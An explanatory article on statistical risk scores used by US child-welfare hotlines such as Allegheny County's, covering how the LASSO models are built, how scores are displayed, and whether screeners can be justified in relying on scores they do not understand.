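# Risk scores in child welfare, and whether workers can rely on a score they do not understand

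## What are child-welfare risk scores, and where are they used?

A child-welfare risk score is a number that a statistical model assigns to a child after someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to a child protection agency. Developers fit the model to records of past families, and it estimates the chance of a later event that authorities would also record, such as a court removing the child from home. The score ranks the child by that estimate, often on a scale from 1 to 20. Some US counties show the score to the workers who answer child abuse hotline calls and decide whether the agency should investigate. The worker still makes the decision, usually without knowing how the model produced the score.

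### From the phone call to the courtroom

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, calls Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry and unwashed all week and has a baby sister at home. This example is invented but follows the county's actual procedure. Teachers are typical callers. State laws require certain professionals to report suspected maltreatment, and professionals made 70.9% of the reports that agencies took up in fiscal 2023, according to *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025), the federal Children's Bureau's compilation of state figures.

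Agencies call the teacher's report a referral. A call screener must either screen it in, so that the agency responds, or screen it out, which closes it or passes it to another body. According to an April 2024 report by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, the screener first checks the teacher's facts against official data, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and looks up all the names in the county's store of linked public records. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the home, the software displays "high-risk protocol" instead of the number and sets the decision to "screen in" by default. A "low-risk protocol" sets the default to screening out, but only if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, so it cannot apply here because of the baby sister.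 In all other cases, the screener sees the number and the software sets no default. Supervisors may override either default, and the county reports that they do so regularly.

The screener has not met the family. She works from old records and a caller's account, which may be second-hand, while other calls wait. The county's intake office makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. In the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), Erin Dalton, the department's director, described making 14,000 to 16,000 a year "with incredibly imperfect information". Supporters of the tools cite the same conditions. FREOPP, a think tank that favours predictive models, wrote in June 2026 that staff make life-altering judgments quickly, with partial records and too many cases.

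If the screener accepts the referral, a different worker visits the home and never sees the score. This investigator determines whether anyone has maltreated the children or may do so, and which services the family needs. Twenty-two states also report an "alternative response" for cases of low or moderate risk, in which the agency offers help and makes no finding about maltreatment. In fiscal 2023, 56.0% of the children whom agencies found to be victims received services, as did 19.9% of the rest. The most drastic response is to remove a child to foster care or another placement. The Children's Bureau counted 105,153 victims who entered foster care after a response that year, along with 40,076 children whom no agency had classed as victims.

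The screening decision matters partly because so many cases end there. The Children's Bureau estimates that agencies received 4,399,000 referrals about some 7,782,000 children in fiscal 2023. In the 46 states that count both screened-in and screened-out referrals, agencies screened in 47.5%. The newest edition of the Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* series, published in January 2026, covers fiscal 2024. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post about that edition, gives its estimates as 4,365,000 referrals and a screen-in rate of 47.1%. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America, gives a smaller, raw count of 4,087,496 referrals, of which agencies screened in 2,058,720. Several states supply only the referrals they screened in, so calculating a rate from these two figures gives a result that is too high, about 50%.

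The national screen-in rate changes with policy. By Child Welfare Monitor's calculation, agencies screened in 57.6% of referrals in 2017, and the share has fallen every year since. Some states attribute the decline to more consistent screening, while the blog's author, who is critical of the trend, suspects a growing reluctance to intervene. The national figures also leave out most Pennsylvania referrals, because the state handles less serious neglect separately, as General Protective Services, and sends none of those referrals to the federal database. There were 176,496 of them in 2024, compared with 41,070 of the more serious kind. The teacher's call would be among the uncounted referrals, which the Allegheny tool scores because state law lets the county decide whether to investigate them.

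If an agency wrongly screens out a child, the child stays in a home where the harm continues and, at worst, dies. The Bureau estimates that 2,000 children died of abuse and neglect in fiscal 2023, 44% of them before their first birthday, though that total does not measure screening errors. If the agency wrongly screens in a family, the family has to let a stranger question the children and judge the home. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press that the front end is the most consequential point of the system because the chance of removal goes up once a family is in contact with an investigator.

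Wrong decisions of either kind are hard to count afterwards. In fiscal 2024, 56.2% of the children who received a response had a finding of "unsubstantiated". Some of those investigations were probably still warranted, because research cited by Child Welfare Monitor found that an unsubstantiated report predicted later reports and children's development almost as well as a substantiated one.

### Judgment, checklists and models

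Until 2016, Allegheny's screeners relied on their own judgment. They had to review the relevant records before deciding, but according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, nobody could find and absorb everything the county held, and different screeners treated similar calls differently. The department also says that nearly 50% of the referrals at the bottom of the risk scale were investigated, while a quarter of those at the top were not. The risk labels seem to come from the model itself, which analysts ran on old referrals, so the comparison shows how often the screeners and the model would have disagreed, but not who was right.

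With a checklist, the worker answers the same questions about every family. In the classic form, each answer carries a fixed number of points, the worker adds them up, and the total places the family in a risk band. The best-known set of these instruments is Structured Decision Making (SDM), and about two thirds of states use some version of its risk tool. Other SDM tools contain criteria for accepting a call. Kentucky has one of these, which legislative staff describe in the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*. The worker goes through pre-screening questions and the allegations, the software recommends a decision, and consultation is possible before the decision becomes final. The staff also list common complaints about the state's intake process, including that it does not link repeated reports and that its neglect questions do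 not distinguish neglect from poverty.

To use a predictive risk model, a worker only has to identify the people involved. The model takes its inputs from databases and can combine far more of them than anyone could enter by hand. But a worker who is surprised by a large model's score cannot trace it to the inputs that raised it, as she could with the answers on a points checklist.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services objects that checklists must be short enough to fill in quickly, often include subjective items, are prone to workers' mistakes, and have rarely been tested on local families. The department is not neutral, since it uses a predictive model instead, but it offers a comparison from a California research project. Analysts compared the 7% of children whom a predictive model ranked highest with an equally large group ranked highest by a checklist, the SDM risk assessment.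 In the model's group, 74.9% went into foster care and 33.0% had a substantiated allegation of abuse, compared with 50.3% and 12.8% in the checklist's group. These differences are large, but they come from the team that built the model, and they show how well each tool identifies children who later have extensive agency involvement. The comparison did not test whether workers make better decisions when they use the model.

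### The terms used to judge a model

Claims about these models use a few statistical terms, which an invented example can explain. In the example, 1,000 children are referred and courts remove 100 of them within two years. Removal is the *target outcome*, the recorded event that the developers fitted the model to predict. The *base rate* is the share of all the children who have that outcome, here 10%. The agency flags the 200 children with the highest scores.

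| | Later removed | Not removed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 |

The 140 children whom the model flagged but no court removed are *false positives*. The 40 whom it did not flag but a court removed are *false negatives*. Both terms compare the model's flags with the record of court removals, so a false positive may be a child who was in danger that nobody proved.

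Of the flagged children in the table, 30% went on to removal. That share depends heavily on the base rate, because even a good model produces many false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose courts remove only 20 of the 1,000 children, and the model still flags 60% of those later removed and roughly 16% of the others. It then flags 12 children correctly and about 152 wrongly, so only 7% of the flagged children go on to removal. A removal rate that low is plausible. Roughly 2 in 100 children in referrals entered foster care soon afterward, based on the Bureau's foster care counts for fiscal 2023 and its estimate of all the children in referrals.

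The *AUC* ("area under the curve") measures how well a model ranks children by risk. It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed than to a randomly chosen child whom no court removed. Random scores would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. *Calibration* measures whether the predicted chances match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, courts will remove about 14 in every 100 children to whom it assigns a 14% chance of removal.

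A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If a model's predicted chances were accurate, halving them all would make every prediction wrong by a factor of two, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the children would not change. A model that assigned 10% to each of the 1,000 children above would be right on average but useless for telling them apart. The score on the screener's display conveys only the ranking, so a 16 does not mean a 16% chance of removal or twice the danger of an 8.

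### How the tools spread

Attempts to formalise decisions about children in care predate the current models. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 publications and describes early statistical work from the second half of the 1980s, including a 1986 program that helped agencies choose placements. The data were limited, and no two agencies collected them in the same way. In 1995 the federal government began to fund automated case-management systems in the states, and the use of regression models, which estimate an outcome from a weighted sum of factors, then rose steeply. Machine learning returned to the field in about 2015. Of the 50 publications, 28 dealt with the risk of future maltreatment.

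Today's hotline scores grew out of work in New Zealand in the early 2010s. Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist at Auckland University of Technology, and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, an American social work researcher, began working together there on a model for the national child welfare system. Vaithianathan and her colleagues built a prototype to predict whether officials would confirm maltreatment of a child by the age of five, but the plan ended after a minister's opposition to it became public. In 2014 Allegheny County invited proposals for making better use of its records and gave the contract to a team led by Vaithianathan that included Putnam-Hornstein. Screeners began using the resulting tool in August 2016.

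The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* calls the tool the first of its kind in child welfare decisions. That is fair if it means the first in routine use, since Los Angeles County had already started testing a system in 2014. Los Angeles dropped that system three years later over thousands of false positives, according to StateScoop's *Won't somebody think of the children*. Oregon introduced a statewide screening tool modeled on Allegheny's in 2018, while Illinois gave up the one it had. In Colorado, Douglas County was using a similar tool by 2022 and Larimer County was testing one. By April 2024, Allegheny listed both as users, along with Arapahoe County and Los Angeles County, which had returned to the idea with a different model. New York City's child welfare agency also scores families for risk, according to a 2025 investigation by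 The Markup included in Georgetown Law's reading list *Data and Automation in Child Welfare*.

The number of agencies using these tools today is uncertain. The commonly cited figure comes from the American Civil Liberties Union's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), which drew on news reports, official documents, public records and the tools' websites. It found that agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered predictive tools, and that agencies in at least 11 states were using them. A state counted as using a tool if at least one agency had one, at any stage of a case, so the figure does not mean that 11 states had statewide hotline systems. There appears to be no newer published national count. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) still relied on the 2021 count in October 2025, although several tools had been abandoned or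 introduced since. Predictive models are probably still the exception. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* reports that most US agencies still use manual tools, and also describes a federal initiative to fund demonstration sites, but it is a technology vendor's page and so a weak source.

In Pittsburgh, the screener has the teacher's account, the family's old records and a risk score of, say, 15. She did not build the model and does not know which records raised or lowered the score. Even the county is inconsistent about what the score means. It describes the score on its web page as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but in its 2024 report as the probability that a judge will order a removal. Before the next call comes in, the screener has to decide whether to rely on the score, set it aside or use it to settle a close case.

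## How is a score calculated, and how much of that can its users see?

Software calculates the score a screener sees by looking up facts about the family, multiplying each one by a weight and adding the results. It converts the total into a probability and ranks that probability against those of past cases. Allegheny County's tool works this way, and so do the tools that Rhema Vaithianathan's research group later developed with two Colorado counties, Douglas and Larimer. The developers, the agency, the worker and the parents each see a different part of the process.

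In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe in detail one of the Colorado tools, which they tested in a randomised trial. They do not name the county, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) identifies it as Larimer.

### Linking the records

A score starts with the people named on the referral. When Allegheny introduced its tool, the county linked records on them from 21 sources, including child protective services, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings. Some people have entries under more than one identification number. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a matching program estimates which entries belong to the same person, but it misses some matches, and the score then leaves out any records under the unmatched number.

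Other gaps are deliberate. The county does not calculate a score when it has only demographic details, such as age and address, on the people involved, as happened with about 10% of referrals in April 2017. State rules also require it to expunge old reports, starting with unfounded ones after a year and 120 days, so the tool cannot count them.

The live tool may also have less data than the developers had. They built the model from completed files, but during a call some of the information is still in temporary tables. At first, programmers wrote some parts of the tool to search the permanent tables, where the data would arrive only later.

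The screener can open most of these records herself. In Larimer, workers could look up nearly everything the model used, before and during the trial. A parent would be well placed to notice if the county had confused her with someone else, but at this stage she often does not know that anyone has called.

### Choosing the features

A *feature* is a fact about the case expressed as a number. Some features are yes-or-no facts, coded 1 or 0, such as whether the child is under one year old. Others are counts, such as the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days, or percentages, such as the percentage of the past 12 months in which a parent was in the county jail.

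The developers prepared 451 features for Allegheny's second version, which the county introduced in late 2018, according to its Department of Human Services' methodology report. Many of them overlap. A referral two months ago counts in at least four: one for whether the child has any earlier referrals, and three for how many there were in the past 90, 365 and 548 days. Other features cover facts a screener would be unlikely to ask about, including whether the call came in before noon, whether the father was 18 or 19 when the child was born, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. If the data for a feature are missing, the software enters a zero, and in many categories another feature records that they were missing. The county left out race because it did not make the score more accurate, but acknowledged that other features, such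 as criminal justice history, correlate with it.

Larimer's tool uses several hundred features, and its developers attribute most of its predictive power to those about the household's past involvement with child protection. The Douglas County tool uses 460 and, unlike Allegheny's, leaves out parents' criminal justice records, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

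For a worker, the most important information the score leaves out may be the report that has just come in. Larimer's model does not use the current allegation, because the text of new referrals never reaches the state servers on which the model runs. A child whose family has no history can therefore get a low score even if the caller describes sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history will probably score high, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Before the trial began, workers learned from examples like these not to decide by the score alone.

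Allegheny's first version left the allegation out too. The county thought the model was best at estimating long-term risk and that the screener could weigh the allegation herself. The second version includes the allegation because screeners asked for it and it gave them more confidence in the score. But the model receives only the allegation's category, such as "Neglect" or "Caregiver Substance Abuse". If a screener files two cases under "Neglect", the model cannot distinguish a child who missed one lunch from a child who has not eaten for days.

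To combine a score with the allegation correctly, a worker needs to know whether the score already uses the allegation. The Larimer score does not, so she has to consider the allegation separately. The Allegheny score already reflects part of it, so a screener who adds the whole allegation to the score counts that part twice.

### Fitting the weights

Developers get the weights from past cases with known outcomes. For Allegheny's second version, they started with 82,211 child-referrals from 2010 to 2014, counting each child once per referral. They kept only the 45,801 that the county had investigated, so the model estimates the chance that a court will remove the child within two years if the agency screens the referral in. Removal is a proxy for harm, and *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the Allegheny tool, examines how design choices like this one can amount to policy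 decisions.

Larimer's developers had far more data, about 500,000 child-referrals, also from 2010 to 2014, from the trial county and others across the state. Douglas County's model came from Denver-area records that did not include the county's own.

The basic form of the model is logistic regression:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x₁ to xₖ are the child's features, b₁ to bₖ are their weights, and p is the estimated probability of removal. The intercept, b₀, is the value of z for a child whose features are all zero. The second line converts the sum z into p, which is between 0 and 1. If z is 0, p is 50%, and p falls as z falls.

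Ordinary logistic regression chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The developers used a variant called the LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which the statistician Robert Tibshirani published in 1996. It chooses the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The first part measures how badly the model fits the n past cases. For each child i, yᵢ is 1 if a court removed the child and 0 if not, and the sum grows when the model gave a low probability to what happened. The second part, the penalty, adds up the sizes of all the weights except the intercept, ignoring plus and minus signs, and multiplies the total by λ, a number the developers set.

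The penalty pulls every weight toward zero, because a larger weight is worthwhile only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. It also makes many weights exactly zero. The penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so if even a tiny weight would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, the feature's best weight is zero. A higher λ removes more features.

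For Allegheny's second version, the developers used *cross-validation* to find the model with the highest AUC. They divided the 32,224 training records into ten parts, fitted the model to nine, checked it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had used every part as the check. Of the 451 features, 126 kept a weight. The others may still be related to removal, since the LASSO can drop a feature that carries nearly the same information as one it keeps.

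The developers ran a final test on another 13,577 records they had held back. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.64 and the LASSO had 0.76. The most likely explanation is that, without a penalty, a model with 451 overlapping features also fits chance patterns in the training records that do not recur in new ones. A random forest, which combined the results of 500 decision trees, and XGBoost, which added up the results of 1,000, are more complicated than the LASSO but also had AUCs of 0.76. The county chose the LASSO partly because a simple set of weights is easier to install and check. Larimer's developers considered the same alternatives and chose the LASSO because it ran faster. Their model's AUC is also 0.76.

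The developers know all the weights, but what others can find out depends on the county. Allegheny has published a list of the 126 features with a short description of each, and its human services department supplies the weights on request. Someone who reads only the list learns that a call before noon affects the score, but not whether it raises or lowers the score. In Larimer, the full list of candidate features is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps confidential which ones the LASSO selected. An outsider can see that the developers considered a feature, but not whether it affects the score.

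### From the sum to a score

A made-up model with three features shows the arithmetic. Suppose callers have reported a ten-month-old girl's family three times before, and a court once removed her older half-brother.

| | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −4.0 |
| Earlier referrals | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Child under one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sibling once removed | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
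| Sum (z) | | | −1.3 |

The probability is 1 / (1 + exp(1.3)), or about 21%.

A fact adds the same weight to any child's sum but can change the probability by different amounts. Without the half-brother's removal, the girl's sum would be −2.3 and her probability 9%, so the removal adds 12 percentage points. For an older child with no earlier referrals, the same fact would raise the probability only from about 2% to 5%. In both cases it multiplies the odds by 2.7. A worker would need to know the rest of a child's record to work out how many percentage points the removal adds.

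The developers then convert the probability into a score from 1 to 20. They sort past child-referrals by their estimated probability and cut the list into 20 equal groups, each containing 5% of the referrals. A new child's score is the number of the group into which her probability falls. In Larimer, the predicted chance of removal is less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at a score of 15, and 48% at a score of 20. The girl's 21% would give her a score from 16 to 19 there.

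Most of the difference in risk is therefore at the top of the scale. Risk rises by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, and by 34 between 15 and 20. The same score can also correspond to different risks in different counties. In Allegheny's test data, courts removed around 55% of the children who scored 20, while in Douglas County a score of 20 corresponded to a 35% chance of removal. In each county, a 20 marks the top 5% of the group the developers used to set the scale.

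In the last step, the software displays the highest score in the household. Suppose the girl has a four-year-old brother with the same family history. He does not get the 0.5 for being under one, so his probability is 14%, and the household gets his sister's higher score. High scores are therefore more common among households than among individual children. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child-referrals, but about 24% of Allegheny's referrals met the conditions for the high-risk protocol under the second version, because one child with such a score is enough.

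An Allegheny screener sees this highest score on a coloured bar that runs from green to red. When the high-risk message replaces the number, she cannot tell an 18 from a 20. Larimer's display lists a score for every child, with the highest most prominent, and shows the predicted chance of removal in a corner, but workers there seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score in their meetings. Douglas County's display has a dial for the score and a chart of removal rates across the whole scale.

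### How Allegheny's versions differ

The Allegheny tool has changed considerably since 2016, although the scale has remained the same.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | August 2016 | November 2018 |
| Predicted events | Removal, and a new referral after a screen-out | Removal only |
| Method | Logistic regression | LASSO |
| Public benefits records | Used | Not used |
| Behavioural health records | Used in detail | Mostly dropped |
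| Birth records | Not used | Used |
| Current allegation | Not used | Used as a category |
| AUC | 0.70 for removal, after a correction | 0.76 |

The first version consisted of two models, one for removal and one for a new referral, and the screener saw the highest score any child received from either. In the developers' example, an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for a new referral, and a younger child scores 7 and 11. The screener would have seen a 15. With the same removal scores, the second version would show a 12, the higher of the two.

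The county stopped predicting new referrals for three reasons. A child could score high because the same people kept calling during a custody dispute. Referrals are also the step at which Black children are most over-represented. Finally, when the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the second model, which predicted referrals, added nothing to the first.

The correction to the AUC followed a mistake in the original test. The developers had divided children between the training data and the test data without keeping siblings together, so the model was partly predicting outcomes for families that were also in its training data. They reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78, which they later acknowledged was too high. Grimon and Mills cite another figure for Allegheny, 0.72, from an internal county report of 2019, so small differences in AUC between the counties' tools should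 not carry much weight.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that a further update came in January 2019, when the available data changed, and the third version in July 2019. Scores from the different versions correlate strongly.

The rules for showing the low-risk message also changed. Under the second version, it appeared only if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. 4% of referrals met both conditions. By April 2024 the county had raised the highest qualifying score to 12 and lowered the minimum age to seven. A referral that scored 10 and whose youngest child was eight would have produced a number in 2019 and a low-risk message in 2024.

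### Secrecy, training and complexity

A score is opaque to a person who does not know how the model produced it, so the same score can be opaque to a worker and clear to a developer. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and the complexity of models that learn from large amounts of data. All three contribute to the opacity of scores in these counties.

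Grimon and Mills do not give a reason for the secrecy required by Larimer's confidentiality agreement. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County. They report that the tool's designers and administrators deliberately told workers little about the model because they feared workers would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

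Some inputs depend on the screener, who chooses the category of the allegation and decides which household members to add. One screener told Kawakami and colleagues about a score that seemed to be high mainly because the referral wrongly included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. A worker who knew the weights could produce such an effect on purpose. But many of the 126 features come from existing records, such as birth certificates and jail rolls, which a screener cannot change by choosing a different category. The fear of manipulation is therefore a reason to withhold the weights of a few features, but a weak reason to tell workers little about the whole model. Telling workers little also fits poorly with the county's openness towards the public, since any screener can find the list of features online.

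The Allegheny County Department of Human Services keeps the score from investigators and courts. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions*, it explains that sharing the score could stigmatise families and give one source of information too much weight in later decisions. In 2019 it was considering whether to show the score to investigation managers and supervisors. Because of these restrictions, the officials whom parents meet do not know the score either. If an agency screens a referral out, the parents may never learn that there was a report or a score.

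The evidence conflicts on how well trained workers in Allegheny understand the tool. In a February 2017 follow-up survey for the county, 94% of screeners said they understood what the score predicted, and 89% said they understood the content of the data behind it. A few years later, Kawakami and colleagues found that most of the workers they met knew very little about how the tool worked or which data it used. Workers remembered a superficial training session on how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall anyone telling them authoritatively which features it used or how it weighted them. The survey measured how well screeners thought they understood the tool within months of its launch, while the researchers watched workers use it and asked them about it. The researchers' finding is probably the better guide to what workers know, although it rests on 13 people. The county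 accepts that there is a gap, and in 2024 it planned a training module for new staff on the science behind the tool.

Larimer's workers were better informed. They knew what the model predicted, what information it used and how steeply the risk rises at the top of the scale, but they received no explanation of why a particular child's score was high or low.

The algorithm's complexity explains less of the workers' difficulty than one might expect. It adds up 126 weighted features, which hardly makes it "too complex to explain to affected stakeholders", a case the Allegheny County Department of Human Services discusses in its 2024 report. A computer could easily list how much each feature contributes to a child's score, but the list could be hard to read. A recent referral counts in several features, so no single weight shows its full effect. The same type of record can also raise the score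 in some cases and lower it in others. Under the first version, receiving public benefits went with a lower score for 45% of families. The direction depended on who received the benefits, which kind, how recently and for how long.

The tool's complexity meant that the county could not always easily establish why a score had come out as it did, even though it employed the analysts and owned the records. The original design called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own code. When staff found an error in a calculation, they had to identify every variable it affected and correct them one by one. The system did not store enough of the intermediate steps, so tracing a suspicious value back to its source took a long time. When the definitions of behavioural health diagnoses changed, some variables rose or fell sharply compared with the data used to set the weights, and the tool had no automatic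 check to flag the change.

Even the invented model with three features would be opaque to a worker who sees only the result. It gives the ten-month-old girl a 21% chance of removal and a ten-year-old with seven earlier referrals and no removed sibling a 23% chance, so the two could easily have the same score. In the girl's case, the screener might want to find out why a court removed her half-brother. In the ten-year-old's case, the screener might ask who made the seven calls, since separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly. She can find both histories in the records, but she cannot tell from the score that it is based on these facts.

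## Can someone be justified in relying on a score without understanding its calculation?

The screener who sees a 15 does not know which records raised it or by how much. In 2009 the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a computer model's process as *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether to believe its results. By this definition, the Allegheny score is opaque to the screener but not to an analyst who has the weights and the family's records. Humphreys also described a stronger form, essential opacity, in which human limitations prevent anyone from knowing all the relevant facts.

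Philosophical arguments about AI mostly concern the stronger form, in which no person or group can follow the calculation. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) discusses medical software of this kind. If someone halted such a program partway, nobody could explain its current state or predict the next one. An analyst could halt Allegheny's much simpler weighted sum after the fortieth of its 126 features and check the subtotal with a calculator. If people may rely on software that nobody can follow, they may presumably rely on Allegheny's sum too.

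### The argument for relying on an opaque score

In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. A score can come from a reliable process that its user does not understand.
3. A user can therefore be justified in believing a score that she does not understand.

*Reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces true beliefs most of the time. Alvin Goldman published the best-known statement of the view in 1979. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, illustrate it with eyesight. A person who sees that a door is closed knows that it is closed, even if she cannot explain how her eyes and brain produce the perception. They also borrow an example from Richard Feldman, in which an expert and a novice both correctly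 identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice guessed, but the expert compared the bird with the many species she remembers, which usually gives the right answer. According to reliabilism, this justifies her belief even though she could not describe the mental process she used.

Durán and Jongsma call their version *computational reliabilism*. Durán had developed it with Nico Formanek for computer simulations, and the 2021 paper applies it to medicine. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right. Durán and Jongsma use four indicators to establish that a program is reliable. Allegheny County and its developers did something that corresponds to each of them.

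| Indicator | What it involves | Example from Allegheny |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking the software against known solutions and its results against real data | The developers tested the second version on 13,577 records they had held back |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether a result depends on one way of building the model | The LASSO, the random forest and XGBoost all had an AUC of 0.76 |
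| History of implementations | Keeping methods that have worked and dropping those that have failed | The county stopped predicting new referrals |
| Expert knowledge | Using the judgment of people who know the field | The county added the current allegation because screeners asked for it |

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) regroups the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates. The second is how well the system incorporates established knowledge about its subject. The third is social, and includes the debates in which researchers try to replicate results and decide whether to accept them.

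Durán gives an example of why technical performance is not enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result reflected some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still argues that no one could justifiably conclude from the network's output that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang did not connect facial traits to any accepted theory of crime. Similarly, whether a child is removed depends on what caseworkers and judges do as well as on what happens at home, so a model can predict removals reliably but still be unreliable at predicting harm.

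In Larimer County, a score of 15 can justify a screener in believing that courts later remove about 14 in 100 children with that score, but it cannot by itself justify her in believing that a particular child is in danger. Even the first belief does not quite fit Durán's definition of a reliable system as one whose outputs are true most of the time, because what happens to one child does not show whether "14%" was true. For probabilities, good calibration together with a high enough AUC is the natural substitute for being true most of the time.

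### Does the worker have to know that the tool is reliable?

Suppose two counties show their screeners a score from 1 to 20. One county's model predicts removals well and the other's is little better than chance, but neither county has told its screeners how accurate its model is. Both screeners believe that a child who scores 19 has a high chance of removal. A strict reliabilist must say that only the first screener is justified, although both have the same information and reason in the same way. Philosophers call this view *externalist* because whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer is unaware of. Smart and colleagues accept this consequence. They hold that the believer does not also have to prove that the process behind the belief is reliable.

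Laurence BonJour objected to externalism in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. The power leads Norman to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. BonJour argued that this belief is irrational from Norman's own point of view and therefore not justified.

An agency needs to know whether its tool is reliable to estimate how many children it will misjudge. But whether a screener did her job properly depends on her reasons for relying on the tool. If she acted on a score from a program that, as far as she knew, nobody had tested, she was careless, even if the program later turns out to be excellent. BonJour's objection therefore seems right for professional decisions, where a worker needs some reason to think that the tool is reliable.

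A screener can get that reason second-hand. Developers and outside researchers can gather the evidence that Durán's indicators require, and the county can tell screeners the results, including how often courts remove children with each score. If a screener has grounds to trust the people who tell her this, and has heard nothing to the contrary, she is in a much better position than Norman, even though she still does not know how the software calculates the score.

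A worker can also lose her justification for relying on a score when she learns something that undermines it, which philosophers call a *defeater*. The Allegheny screener who noticed that a referral wrongly included a jailed father had a defeater for that family's score. The tool was still as reliable on average, but she was no longer justified in relying on that score.

### What would understanding the calculation add?

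A screener who had all the weights could recalculate a score of 15 and confirm that the software had added correctly. But she would need records of later outcomes to know whether courts remove 14% or 4% of the children who score 15. Durán similarly argues that it is circular to justify the face classifier's output by citing the functions that produced it.

Developers often try to make a black box transparent by using a second program to show how the first reached its result, for example with a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered. Durán and Jongsma also argue that users then need a reason to trust the second program, which may misrepresent the first. This is a good argument against relying on explanatory programs without testing them, but it does not apply to a weighted sum, because the list of weights is the model itself. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent, because they introduce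 computational reliabilism as a theory that does not require transparency but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

Seeing the calculation can help someone discover that a tool is unreliable, although it cannot show that the tool is reliable. When the definitions of behavioural health diagnoses changed in Allegheny, an analyst who knew which features used them could work out which scores might be wrong. The county needs someone who can do this, but it does not have to be the screener, as long as she hears about the problem.

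### Does average reliability cover an unusual child?

A well-calibrated model can be badly wrong about a particular kind of child. Suppose 1,000 children in Larimer score 15, and courts later remove 140 of them, exactly the predicted 14%. Suppose also that 50 of the 1,000 live with an adult who lost custody of other children in another state, and the model has no records from that state. If courts remove 25 of these 50, the other 950 children account for 115 removals, a rate of about 12%. The 14% prediction is then right for the whole group, but slightly too high for most of the children and far too low for the 50.

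Reliabilism does not clearly settle whether a screener would be justified in believing the 14% for one of the 50. She would be using the score, which is a reliable process, but she would also be using it for a child with an important record in another state, which is an unreliable one. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this objection to reliabilism, known as the *generality problem*, in 1998, and philosophers still have not agreed on a solution.

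If nobody has told the screener about the other state, 14% is the best estimate available to her. If the caller mentions it, she has information that the model lacks, and she should think the chance is considerably higher. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a similar example in 1954. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but it would not be sensible to use the formula after his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg.

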